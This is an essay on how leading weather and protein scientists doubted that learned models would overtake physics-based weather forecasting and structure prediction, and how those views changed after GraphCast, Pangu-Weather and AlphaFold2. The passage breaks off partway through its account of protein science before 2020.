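# Expert doubts before deep learning overtook physics-based weather forecasting and protein structure prediction

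## How weather and protein structures were predicted before deep learning

In both weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, neural networks (computer programs that learn from examples) overtook methods that specialists had refined for decades. Since the 1950s, weather services had made forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on computers, a method called numerical weather prediction (NWP). Structural biologists had predicted a protein's shape from its chemical sequence by copying the known structures of related proteins or by calculating the forces between atoms. Many leading specialists in both fields doubted that a learned model would do better soon. Learned models then outperformed the older methods on the standard tests. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did so for proteins in November 2020, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast did so for weather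 by the end of 2022. How wrong the doubters were depends on what "better" means, which in turn depends on how the older methods worked.

### The weather forecast

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by measuring the current state of the atmosphere and using the equations of physics to calculate how it would change. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe how this idea led to the first computer experiments in Princeton in 1950 and the first real-time forecasts in Stockholm in 1954. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, divide the modern process into four successive steps: observations, data assimilation, the physics-based model and post-processing.

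Satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships supply the observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, takes in around 800 million of them a day, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). Even this many are not enough, because the model needs a temperature, a wind and a humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid, and the observations are scattered, of uneven quality and often indirect. Satellites, for example, measure radiation, from which temperature must be inferred.

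Data assimilation fills this gap by taking a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which has a value everywhere, and correcting it towards the observations. Since 1997, ECMWF has done this with 4D-Var, which searches for the course of the atmosphere over a window of several hours that best fits both the earlier forecast and the observations, giving each more weight where its expected error is small. The result, called the "analysis", is the best estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. The physics-based model is therefore used even before the main forecast begins, both to supply the first guess and to link observations from different hours.

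ECMWF's model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), steps forward in time from the analysis. Its equations express the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, together with the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. Nobody can solve them exactly, so the computer solves them approximately on the grid, which by 2015 had about half a billion points. Approximate formulas called "parameterisations" represent the average effect of anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single thundercloud or turbulence near the ground. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasting centres also run an ensemble of several dozen forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread of these forecasts indicates how far to trust any one of them. Post-processing then removes known biases and adds local detail. All this takes a lot of computing power. In 2020 a single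 ten-day forecast at 10 km resolution took about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores, as Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) noted in *WeatherBench*, a public benchmark for learned weather models.

Weather centres produce a reanalysis, a consistent record of past weather with no gaps, by running data assimilation over old observations with one fixed version of the model. ECMWF's current reanalysis is ERA5. It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a 31 km grid with 137 vertical levels, and it uses the IFS version that was in service in 2016, according to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, usually from 1979 onwards, when satellite data become plentiful. Some ERA5 variables jump where the observing system changed, and its rainfall often differs from gauge measurements. Its successor, ERA6, will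 have a 14 km grid. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues say they expect to publish the first part towards the end of 2027.

ERA5 combines measurements with output from a physics-based weather model, which filled in what the instruments missed. A network that trains on ERA5 therefore learns from half a century of work on numerical weather prediction, including its biases.

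Unlike most scientists, weather forecasters can check their predictions against the real outcome every day. For medium-range forecasts, which look about two days to two weeks ahead, they usually check Z500, the height at which air pressure has fallen to 500 hectopascals. This is about 5.5 km up, and a map of it shows the large highs, lows and waves that steer the weather below. By convention, Z500 is reported as geopotential, which is height multiplied by gravitational acceleration, in m²/s². The usual score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and truth across all grid points, with less weight given to points near the poles, where grid cells are smaller.

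Some figures from WeatherBench, for the years 2017 and 2018, give a feeling for the scale.

| Forecast of Z500 | RMSE at 3 days (m²/s²) | RMSE at 5 days (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pattern stays as it is | 936 | 1,033 |
| Average for the week of the year | 816 | 816 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 |

Dividing by gravity turns the three-day IFS error into about 16 metres of height, against about 83 for the weekly average.

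Blurred forecasts can score better on RMSE than sharp ones, which matters for learned models. If a forecast puts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, RMSE penalizes it twice, once where the storm should be and once where the forecast puts it. RMSE penalizes a blurred forecast with no sharp storm less. The average of an ensemble therefore scores very well, although it does not resemble any weather that could occur.

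Bauer and colleagues estimated that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. In *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, Simmons and Hollingsworth had found a similar rate in the northern hemisphere over an earlier decade. Better satellites, better data assimilation, finer grids and better parameterisations each contributed a little. Any competing method therefore had to match forecasts that were still improving.

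### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from the gene, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. Because the sequence determines the shape, it should be possible to compute the shape from the sequence. This is the main part of what biologists call the protein folding problem.

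*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reviews half a century of attempts to predict protein structures. The most reliable methods used a related protein as a template. Proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged so far that the resemblance is hard to detect. A template method searches the database of known structures for such a relative, aligns the two sequences and bases the new model on the relative's structure. Better search tools found increasingly distant relatives, but the method doesn't work for a protein with no detectable relative of known structure. Even with a good template, the early models were seldom closer to the true structure than the template itself.

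Physics-based methods tried to predict a protein's structure without using related proteins. A folded protein sits in a state of low energy, so these methods used an energy function for the forces between its atoms and searched for the shape that minimised it. This approach is the counterpart of NWP, but it worked far less well. In the first public test, in 1994, energy minimisation seemed to make the models' errors larger. Later versions had some impressive successes on small proteins but did not scale to bigger ones. Deep learning had to beat working physics-based models in weather forecasting, whereas in protein prediction the main competing method was already statistical.

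Evolution provided a third source of information. Suppose two amino acids lie far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one of them, a matching change in the other may be needed to keep the fold stable. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related sequences, a correlation called the coevolution signal. Enough such pairs give a map of which parts of the chain touch, which constrains the protein's shape. For years the maps were poor because analysts examined one pair at a time and could not tell direct contact from indirect association. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together. From around 2010, direct coupling analysis fitted all the pairs at once and distinguished direct contacts from indirect associations much better. In 2017, researchers showed that neural networks could use the signal better still,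 and could estimate distances as well as contacts.

Researchers know all this with some confidence because they test their methods blind. In the early 1990s, several groups reported successes on proteins whose structures they already knew. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. It has run every two years since. The organisers collect protein sequences whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

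CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid lies from its true position. They count the percentage of atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 50% of its atoms within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 80. Because the score counts the atoms that are close to their true positions, one badly misplaced loop does not ruin the score of an otherwise good model, as it would with RMSE. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide: a score around 20 is close to random, around 50 means the overall fold is right, above 80 means the details are increasingly right too, and above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built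 from experimental data. By this measure, protein structure predictions improved little from CASP5 in 2002 to CASP12 in 2016, while weather forecasters gained more than a day of lead time.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with arbitrary values. The computer feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this with other examples, many thousands or millions of times. For the weather, an example might be the ERA5 state at noon, with the ERA5 state at six in the evening as the correct answer. The network is not given the equations of motion. To forecast five days ahead, the trained network makes twenty six-hour forecasts in a row, using each one as the input for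 the next. For proteins, the input is a sequence, usually with related sequences, and the correct answer is a structure from experiment.

A neural network should be tested on data that played no part in its training, which is easy to get wrong with weather data. The atmosphere at one o'clock looks much like the atmosphere at noon, so if a researcher picks test hours at random from the archive, the network will have trained on nearly identical hours. WeatherBench avoids this by reserving two whole years for testing. Schultz and colleagues found several environmental studies that had not separated their data this carefully and had drawn overly optimistic conclusions, so some caution about early claims for neural networks was justified.

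### Ripe for what?

A scientific problem is ripe at a given date if a learned model, using the data and methods available then, could match or beat the established method. A problem can be ripe for years before anyone tries hard enough to find out. One success shows that the problem is ripe, and if the model relied on old data and familiar techniques, the problem had been ripe for some time. A failure is much weaker evidence that a problem isn't ripe, since a larger network or a longer training run might have succeeded at the same date.

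A problem can also be ready for deep learning to succeed in one sense but not in another. For example, "deep learning beats weather forecasting" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

In the most modest sense, deep learning overtakes an older method when a learned model gets better standard scores, such as a lower RMSE on Z500 for weather or a higher GDT for protein structures. The model might still need the older method to run.

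A stronger claim is that the learned model can take over one step of the workflow. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) used Pangu-Weather this way at ECMWF. They started it from the same analysis as the IFS, so the network replaced the physics-based model for the forecast itself. The system still depended on NWP for its starting state, which came from data assimilation, and for its training data, which came from ERA5.

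The strongest claim is that learned models can replace the whole workflow, from raw observations to finished forecast. Schultz and colleagues asked in 2021 whether they could, and the question is only partly settled. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, note that models trained on reanalysis have overtaken operational NWP, while global models that learn from observations alone still trail it by a significant margin. Their system, ObsCast, uses no NWP data at any stage and beats operational forecasts of conditions near the ground for up to 18 hours, except that its temperature forecasts are slightly worse at the longest lead times. But it covers only the contiguous United States and Europe, and 18 hours is well short of the medium range. Google's latest model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues,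 2026), falls between the two stronger claims because it uses a physics-based analysis along with raw satellite images that are at least five hours newer.

Protein prediction progressed similarly. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids and a separate minimisation step to build the protein's shape from them. AlphaFold2 was a single network trained to predict structure from sequence, although it still draws on databases that experimenters spent decades filling.

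GraphCast's scores disprove any 2021 prediction that no neural network would soon match the IFS on Z500, but they don't disprove a prediction that networks would still need data assimilation for some time.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- **2018:** Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF publish a small network, trained on ERA5, that steps the global weather forward an hour at a time. The first AlphaFold comes top at CASP13.
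- **2019:** Jonathan Weyn and colleagues forecast Z500 over the northern hemisphere with an image-processing type of network.
- **2020:** WeatherBench gives researchers a common dataset and common scores. In November CASP14 announces AlphaFold2's results.
- **February 2021:** Schultz and colleagues publish their review of whether deep learning could replace NWP.
- **2022:** Ryan Keisler, and then Jaideep Pathak and colleagues, publish networks that rival the IFS on some variables. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast follow before the end of the year.
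- **2023:** ECMWF scientists compare Pangu-Weather with the IFS from the same starting conditions.
- **2024:** ECMWF researchers publish experiments in forecasting directly from observations.
- **2025:** A Google model specialised in tropical cyclones produces operational forecasts through the hurricane season.
- **May 2026:** Zhao and colleagues present ObsCast.
- **September 2026:** Google's WeatherNext 3 is in operation, with a new global forecast every hour.
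- **3 November 2026:** ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that runs every day in real time without an analysis and without reanalysis in its training.
- **4 December 2026:** ECMWF announces experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead, in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

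## What weather scientists wrote between 2018 and 2021, and what they said later

Between 2018 and 2021, several leading weather scientists published doubts about learned weather models. Most wrote that success would be difficult, or that they could not yet see how it would happen. Palmer (2020), an Oxford physicist who had helped to build ECMWF's ensemble forecasts, went much further and predicted in *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* that AI would never seriously compete with NWP for forecasts seven to ten days ahead. The milder doubts mattered too, because ECMWF shared them and for several years regarded learned forecasts as an interesting research problem but a poor investment.

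### 2018 and 2019: an open question

ECMWF scientists were among the first to try forecasting the weather with neural networks. In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) trained a small network to forecast Z500 and drew on this to ask whether such networks could ever rival the best physics-based models. They called this "an open question". They concluded, slightly more pessimistically, that it would be difficult for learned models to compete in medium-range and long-range forecasts, but they gave no timeframe.

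Dueben and Bauer had several reasons for doubt. A weather model has to link events that are far apart, as when storms in the tropics send out waves that shift the jet stream at higher latitudes. They thought a competitive network would need at least as many variables as a conventional model, which could have up to a billion. Their own networks did much worse with time steps longer than an hour, and they expected finer grids to require even shorter steps. None of the networks stayed stable for more than two weeks. They also worried about data, because satellite records covered only a few decades, during which the climate had changed. Reanalysis offered complete and consistent data, but the flaws of the physics-based model behind it would limit any network trained on it. They wrote that more data and longer training could make up for a bad design only to a limited extent.

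Still, they saw no reason in principle why a network that knew no physics could not forecast the weather, and they raised the possibility that models which solve the equations "may become obsolete". Their pessimism covered only networks that step the whole atmosphere forward on a grid. They exempted networks that predict broad patterns such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, because an anonymous referee had objected. The referee agreed that beating physics-based models would be a challenge, but was much less convinced that this applied to forecasts months ahead, where those models make large errors. Over the next three years, other weather scientists also came to see seasonal forecasts as the easier target.

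In September 2019 researchers met at Corpus Christi College in Oxford to discuss machine learning in weather and climate prediction. Chantry, Christensen and colleagues introduced the workshop's papers in 2021 in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*. They called the complete replacement of physics-based models "Hard AI". "Medium AI" meant improving forecasts, or parts of a model, with tools that learn from observations. "Soft AI" meant training a network to imitate an existing part of a model so that it runs faster. The participants discussed Hard AI at length but did not agree on whether it was likely to outperform conventional methods for medium-range or climate prediction.

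The specialists in high-performance computing were optimistic because they expected chips designed for deep learning to multiply the available computing power within a few years. Chantry and colleagues were also struck by the pace of AI research, which they estimated at about a hundred new papers a day. The disagreement was therefore partly between professions, since computing specialists worked with technology that was growing very fast, while the weather record gains only one year of data each year.

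In a review that appeared alongside the workshop papers, Schultz and colleagues reported that weather scientists' two main reservations were that nobody could explain how a deep network reached its answer and that nothing forced its forecasts to obey physical laws. Schultz and colleagues also criticised some sceptics for trying rather simple networks and then using the poor results to dismiss far more powerful ones.

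### 2020: not enough data

In his essay of 11 June 2020, Palmer mainly argued that weather services around the world should pool their money to build global ensembles on a grid of 1 to 3 km, with at least 50 forecasts at a time. He hoped this would give aid agencies a week's warning of disasters like the 2018 floods in Kerala, India. In his plan, AI would turn the global forecast into local ones, down to the scale of a postcode. He thought this promising enough that national services should stop running their own regional models by 2030.

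Palmer thought it "extremely unlikely" that AI could completely replace NWP for medium-range forecasts. He also did not believe that AI would "ever compete seriously with NWP" at seven to ten days. He was wrong about the competition, since learned models now beat the IFS on most medium-range scores. His prediction about complete replacement has held so far. ECMWF still runs the IFS and most learned forecasts still start from a physics-based analysis, though the year in Palmer's title has not yet arrived.

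His main reason was a shortage of data. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool had estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two states of the northern hemisphere's atmosphere that matched to within the error of the observations. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Palmer took this as a sign that a network would need an impossible amount of training data. He also argued that the features of the starting state that matter most for a forecast several days ahead are often small and weak, and only later grow into large weather systems. He expected a network with limited data to learn the strong, common patterns and miss these features.

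He conceded more to AI on seasonal forecasts. He wrote that it was already becoming competitive there, but mainly because the physics-based models were so poor, and that the right response was to improve them. He thought AI was useless on its own for climate change because it would have to extrapolate to conditions nobody has observed.

Palmer presented the same vision at a webinar later that month. The organisers' summary, the Global Weather Enterprise Forum's *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020), records that he saw great potential in AI but warned about the "tremendous amount of training data needed". The participants agreed that private companies had a lot of experience with AI and that weather services should use it to adapt global forecasts to local conditions. Palmer had named Google, IBM and Microsoft in his essay as companies that could supply such software.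 Two and a half years later, Google DeepMind published its own global forecast model.

Dueben, by then ECMWF's coordinator for machine learning, gave a talk the same year called *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*. He showed the small network from 2018, asked "Is this the future?" and answered "Unlikely". The simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to make them more complex, and there were only about 40 years of data. But he also said the field was making a lot of progress. On another slide he asked what machine learning for weather prediction would look like in ten years, and his answers ranged from "no long-term effect" to the replacement of conventional models. He said the uncertainty was still very large. His forecast has held up better than any other from these years, although it ruled out almost nothing.

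Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model that scored better on the WeatherBench test than any earlier learned model. It was about as good as a version of the physics-based IFS with a grid of roughly 200 km. In the plain-language summary of *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020), they wrote that a large gap to the best physics-based models remained, and that a purely data-driven approach was "unlikely" to close it because there was not enough training data. They had found that larger networks increasingly memorised their training examples, and they referred readers to Palmer for the theory.

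Rasp and Thuerey were much less sure in the body of the paper than in its summary. They did not know whether finer grids would keep improving the forecasts. They mentioned recent work in which networks improved again when researchers made them even larger, despite memorising their training data. They also thought that training on all the available high-resolution climate simulations would help greatly, though probably not enough to challenge operational models with a 10 km grid.

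### 2021: breakthroughs and a ten-year plan

In their introduction to the Oxford papers, Chantry and colleagues thought Hard AI had a good chance at forecasts a couple of hours ahead, because errors have little time to build up. For the medium range, they wrote that it was "currently difficult to envisage" Hard AI outperforming numerical models. Learned forecasts lost their skill after a few days and were hard to keep stable and consistent with the conservation laws. There were also only about 10,000 days of good observations to learn from, or less than 30 years. They thought Hard AI was more likely to succeed at seasonal forecasts, for the reason the referee had given in 2018, and least likely to succeed at climate projections.

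Palmer and Dueben were two of the four people who signed this text, which is much milder than Palmer's essay from the previous year. The reasons are nearly the same in both, but the later text omits the word "ever". "Currently difficult to envisage" describes what someone could imagine in 2021, and it would be compatible with success in 2022.

In an often-quoted remark, Schultz and colleagues wrote that deep learning would need "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" before it could replace numerical weather models. They meant the whole workflow, including data assimilation, so GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not prove them wrong. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but concluded that nobody could yet say whether deep learning would advance enough to replace them.

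Their reasons were mostly about data. Observations have gaps and errors that drift over time. The most important events are also rare. A decade of data from any one place in Germany would include fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain. Other fields had found partial remedies for each of these problems, but no method could deal with all of them at once.

Events have contradicted one guess by Schultz and colleagues, that deep learning would be better suited to replacing the entire workflow than the physics-based model alone. They reasoned that going from observations to forecasts is a single large data problem, whereas the model in the middle, with its grid and equations, belongs to the older approach. Deep learning replaced that model first, and as of 2026 it has not replaced the rest of the workflow.

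ECMWF also published a roadmap for machine learning in 2021, with five objectives for the next ten years. According to *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, its 2025 fiftieth-anniversary history, ECMWF championed combinations of machine learning and physics in the roadmap. Its researchers were already using neural networks to correct biases during data assimilation and to imitate slow parts of the IFS, and they used decision trees, a simpler kind of machine learning, to improve rainfall forecasts. These were sensible projects, and several have proved useful. The roadmap was also a plan rather than a prediction, and an organisation can favour modest projects simply because they will be useful sooner. But the plan covered ten years, and ECMWF put a fully learned forecast model into service in February 2025, less than halfway through.

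### How firm the doubts were

| Statement | Claim | Time horizon | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueben and Bauer, 2018 | Learned models will find it difficult to compete at medium and long range | None | Caution; they also called the matter open |
| Palmer, June 2020 | AI is extremely unlikely to replace NWP completely at medium range | The essay looks ahead to 2030 | Firm prediction |
| Palmer, June 2020 | AI will not seriously compete at seven to ten days | Ever | Flat prediction |
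| Dueben, 2020 | Networks like the one from 2018 are unlikely to be the future | None; very wide range for ten years ahead | Caution |
| Rasp and Thuerey, 2020 | Purely data-driven models are unlikely to close the gap | None | Firm in the summary, hedged in the discussion |
| Chantry and colleagues, 2021 | It is difficult to envisage success at medium range | "Currently" | Caution |
| Schultz and colleagues, 2021 | Replacing the whole workflow needs fundamental breakthroughs | "One day" | Caution, about a larger goal |
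| ECMWF's roadmap, 2021 | Combining machine learning with physics is the way to go | Ten years | A plan |

Only one entry in the table is an unqualified prediction that learned models have since proved wrong. Rasp and Thuerey's summary comes close to being another. The others are hard to judge because they use words like "difficult" without giving a date. Beating the IFS was difficult in that it took four more years and the resources of some very large companies.

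These eight opinions are also not fully separate. Dueben contributed to four of them. Palmer wrote two and signed a third, and Rasp and Thuerey relied on him for their theoretical argument. Schultz and colleagues, who worked at a supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany, were the most independent of the group and the most open to the idea that numerical models might disappear. "The experts" who are said not to have expected learned models to win were largely a small circle in Oxford and Reading whose members read and cited one another.

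These researchers knew the subject better than almost anyone. Dueben and Bauer had built one of the first learned global models, and Rasp and Thuerey had built the best one of 2020. They were doubting their own work after seeing its results.

### The optimists

The most persistent optimists among weather scientists were at the University of Washington. Jonathan Weyn and Dale Durran, working with the computer scientist Rich Caruana, published their first machine-learning forecasts in 2019 and a better model in 2020. By April 2022, Durran, Weyn and colleagues were confident enough to title a talk *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*.

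Their first argument was that a learned model makes a forecast a hundred to a thousand times faster than a physics-based one. A weather centre could therefore run an ensemble of about a thousand forecasts instead of a few dozen, and better estimate the chance of extreme weather. They thought this could be especially valuable for forecasts a few weeks to a few months ahead.

They also pointed out that NWP is only partly based on physics. The equations for large-scale air currents come from physics, and mathematicians can check how accurately a computer solves them. But modellers judge the parameterisations, such as those for clouds and rain, by whether they work. Durran and colleagues showed a diagram of one widely used cloud scheme, in which dozens of processes turn vapour, droplets, ice and snow into one another. If a model already contains so much trial and error, letting a network learn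 the whole model from data is a smaller step than it seems.

The sharpest disagreement with the sceptics was about how many variables a network needs. Dueben and Bauer had expected a competitive network to need at least as many as a conventional model. Durran and colleagues suspected that physics-based models use far more variables than are needed to describe the atmosphere, because solving the equations accurately requires a fine grid. Their model used only a few variables at each point on a grid with a spacing of about 150 to 200 km. It ran freely for a simulated year with no physical constraints, whereas the networks of 2018 had broken down within two weeks.

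The optimists were right on this point. ECMWF later noted that the models that overtook the IFS typically use about 13 vertical levels and six-hour time steps, while the IFS uses 137 levels and nine-minute steps.

In 2020 it was still reasonable to side with the sceptics. On the WeatherBench test, the Washington group's model had more than twice the error of the operational IFS at three days. The April 2022 talk is good evidence of what the optimists thought and why, but they deserve credit for foresight mainly because of the papers of 2019 and 2020, because two months before the talk Ryan Keisler, working alone, had already published a network that outperformed the main American global model.

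### What the same scientists said later

An April 2022 version of Palmer's essay still contains both of his predictions about AI. Rasp and Thuerey were citing the argument about training data in 2020, so he had evidently made it from the start and kept it after Keisler's result. That is only weak evidence of what he believed in 2022, because people who revise an old essay often have one particular correction in mind and do not reconsider the rest.

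ECMWF's scientists changed their minds in public in June 2023. In *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting*, Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2023) recalled that for some years learned models had been no better than a very coarse version of the IFS. ECMWF had provisionally concluded that such models would probably never enter daily service and were "not a wise investment". The models then improved very quickly between February 2022 and April 2023. Matthew Chantry was the first author of both this article and the 2021 paper that had found such a success difficult to envisage. He and his colleagues joked that ECMWF now had "extra routes" to add to its roadmap, but insisted that conventional modelling was far from obsolete, since the learned models still depended on the IFS.

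The anniversary history gives the same account of the years before 2022, when ECMWF and other weather centres treated Hard AI as a "testbed and scientific playground" for new kinds of network and did not consider it a serious alternative for daily forecasts. ECMWF then changed its mind and set up a four-year machine learning project in the summer of 2023. It had a first system of its own running by October and put a learned ensemble into service in July 2025. ECMWF now expects learned models to become the default tool for most forecasting, but thinks physics-based models are unlikely to disappear in the foreseeable future, because they offer a wider range of products and might cope better with something unprecedented, such as the effect of a large volcanic eruption on the weather.

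By then it was also clear that the sceptics had the order wrong. The referee of 2018, Palmer, and Chantry and colleagues had all thought that seasonal forecasts would be easier to beat than medium-range ones, with some early successes on El Niño in mind. But for forecasts of the whole atmosphere, learned models beat physics-based ones at the medium range first. ECMWF reported that by 2025 versions of its learned model were also beating the IFS on several key measures a few weeks ahead, but it still described predictions for a season or longer as a challenge.

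Palmer returned to the subject in November 2024, when the World Meteorological Organization gave him its highest prize. *IMO Prize Lecture 2024* (Palmer, 2024) called the arrival of AI forecasts a revolution and accepted that they had matched ECMWF's headline scores. Palmer did not mention that he had predicted the opposite. He said time would tell whether forecasters would still need NWP, a much less confident answer than his earlier "extremely unlikely". He guessed that future forecasts would combine AI and physics. He compared this to the start of his career at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, when forecasts for the coming months blended statistical methods with the first physics-based models.

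His reasons had also changed. In the lecture he did not mention the shortage of training data, which had been central to his case in 2020. He argued instead that climate change is producing weather more extreme than anything in the training data, and that statistical methods are unreliable outside the range of the data they were trained on. He had used this argument in 2020 only against AI projections of the distant climate, but by 2024 he applied it to forecasts of next week's weather too. He also wondered whether a learned ensemble would have predicted the storm of October 1987, which devastated parts of southern England after forecasters had failed to warn of it.

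By March 2026, Palmer's doubts had shifted from what AI could do to how far the public should rely on it. Nath and Palmer (2026), in *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, called for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies adopt AI widely. This view is compatible with accepting all of the learned models' headline scores.

Alan Thorpe, a former head of ECMWF, has changed his view less. He co-wrote the 2015 review that called the progress of NWP a "quiet revolution", and sat on the panel at Palmer's webinar in 2020. In *Machine learning and physics in weather forecasting*, an exchange with Pappenberger from 2024 or later, he still thought the training data were unlikely to contain enough information for accurate prediction, because the atmosphere is so complex and observations are so sparse. He wanted physics-based models to remain at the core of the forecasting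 system.

Learned models were already matching the IFS on standard scores, but Thorpe thought that RMSE could mislead and that a good forecast should also be physically consistent. Learned models tended to make weather fronts too weak, for example. He and Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's deputy director-general, also discussed a cold spell in January 2024, when three-day average temperatures fell below −30°C in parts of northern Europe. The IFS predicted this, but ECMWF's learned model went no lower than −26°C. A single cold spell is limited evidence, but errors like this matter to the people who live there.

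The two men disagreed most clearly about doing without physics altogether. Thorpe's intuition was that it was neither possible nor desirable to train and run a sufficiently skilful model on observations alone. Pappenberger was fairly certain that machine-learning models would eventually forecast directly from observations, though he thought it too early to say whether physics-based models would disappear. ECMWF's daily prototype supports Pappenberger's prediction, but global systems of this kind still trail NWP, which is consistent with Thorpe's doubt that they could be skilful enough.

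Some of the early doubters now favour deep learning. Rasp is the first author of the paper on Google's WeatherNext 3. Dueben (2025) told an ECMWF audience that "the quiet revolution is dead", borrowing "quiet revolution" from Bauer and Thorpe, who had used it ten years earlier. He added that models with kilometre-scale grids had improved forecasts of rain and tropical cyclones but had brought only limited gains in global scores. Palmer had made such models his top priority in 2020, though chiefly for extreme weather, which global scores measure poorly.

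### Hindsight

The later accounts need more caution than the earlier ones. In 2023, ECMWF's scientists wrote that learned forecasts had seemed a poor investment, but by then that judgement had proved wrong. Their account is probably accurate, because it fits both ECMWF's 2021 plan and Dueben's 2020 slides. Still, people describing a revolution are tempted to understate how much was happening before it. The anniversary history that mentions the "playground" also credits ECMWF with the first paper on Hard AI for the medium range.

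Memory for dates is unreliable too. In his lecture Palmer placed the revolution towards the end of 2023 and credited it to Huawei, whose scientists had released their results in November 2022. The slip is harmless in a lecture, but it would matter to anyone asking how long the doubts lasted after the evidence changed.

The quotations from 2018 to 2021 are also a selective record, even though nobody wrote them with hindsight. People look for them now because they know what happened later, and a confident "never" is more memorable than an expression of uncertainty. None of these documents is a survey, so they cannot show how many weather scientists agreed with Palmer in 2020, how many agreed with the computing specialists in Oxford, or how many had not thought much about the question.

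## What protein scientists expected before November 2020, and what they said later

Written predictions of failure are much rarer in protein science than in weather forecasting, and it is hard to find one from a protein scientist before November 2020 as blunt as Palmer's prediction that AI would never seriously compete with NWP. Reviews of the protein folding problem mostly described slow progress and listed the remaining work. The few specialists who gave a date for predicting a protein's overall shape thought it might take four to ten years. AlphaFold2 still astonished them, because they had expected such accuracy to come later and in smaller steps.

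### Early optimism and a long plateau

Protein scientists had more often claimed success too early than denied that it was possible. In *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024), John Moult recalls that papers regularly claimed to have solved the folding problem in the years before he helped found CASP. CASP's blind tests ended these claims. After the second round, in 1996, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one of the assessors joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", as Lupas and colleagues recount.

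Ten years later, experts were more optimistic. *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* (2007), a review, called structure prediction "quite good". The next year, Dill, Ozkan and colleagues wrote in *The Protein Folding Problem* (2008) that prediction had become as much a matter of "inference and machine learning" as of physics, and that thirty years earlier it had "seemed impossible". In August 2008, *Science* published the views of several leading protein scientists under the title "Problem Solved (sort of)", according to *Predicting protein shape*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco.

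Predictions described as "quite good" were still far from experimental accuracy. For small proteins, the programs of 2008 often came within about 2 to 6 Å of the true structure. Dill and colleagues wanted errors routinely below 3 Å, including for large proteins and folds nobody had seen before. They also wanted methods that could handle membrane proteins and predict how proteins bind to one another. They treated these as remaining goals and did not suggest that any were impossible.

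Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, were more cautious. They wrote that overall progress at CASP had slowed since 2004. For about 10% of the proteins in the test, the best predictions scored at least 85 GDT, which they considered accurate enough to start a search for drugs. Matching that on the other 90% was still a challenge, and they did not estimate how long it would take. They thought new ways of inferring contacts from sequences alone would probably improve predictions. These methods used the coevolution signal, on which AlphaFold later relied.

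They also called it "critical" to improve physics-based methods, because they wanted to study proteins that move, proteins that have no fixed shape and proteins in membranes, and the databases held too few examples of these to copy from. They did not claim that only physics could deliver accurate structures. Physics-based methods had also just had a rare success, when a purpose-built computer simulated the folding of 12 small proteins and came within 4.5 Å of their real structures.

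Writing after a solution had come, Lupas and colleagues said the plateau at CASP had led some in the field to wonder whether one ever would. But Saplakoglu reports that in 2014 Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, predicted two structures so well that one CASP assessor thought Baker might have solved the problem.

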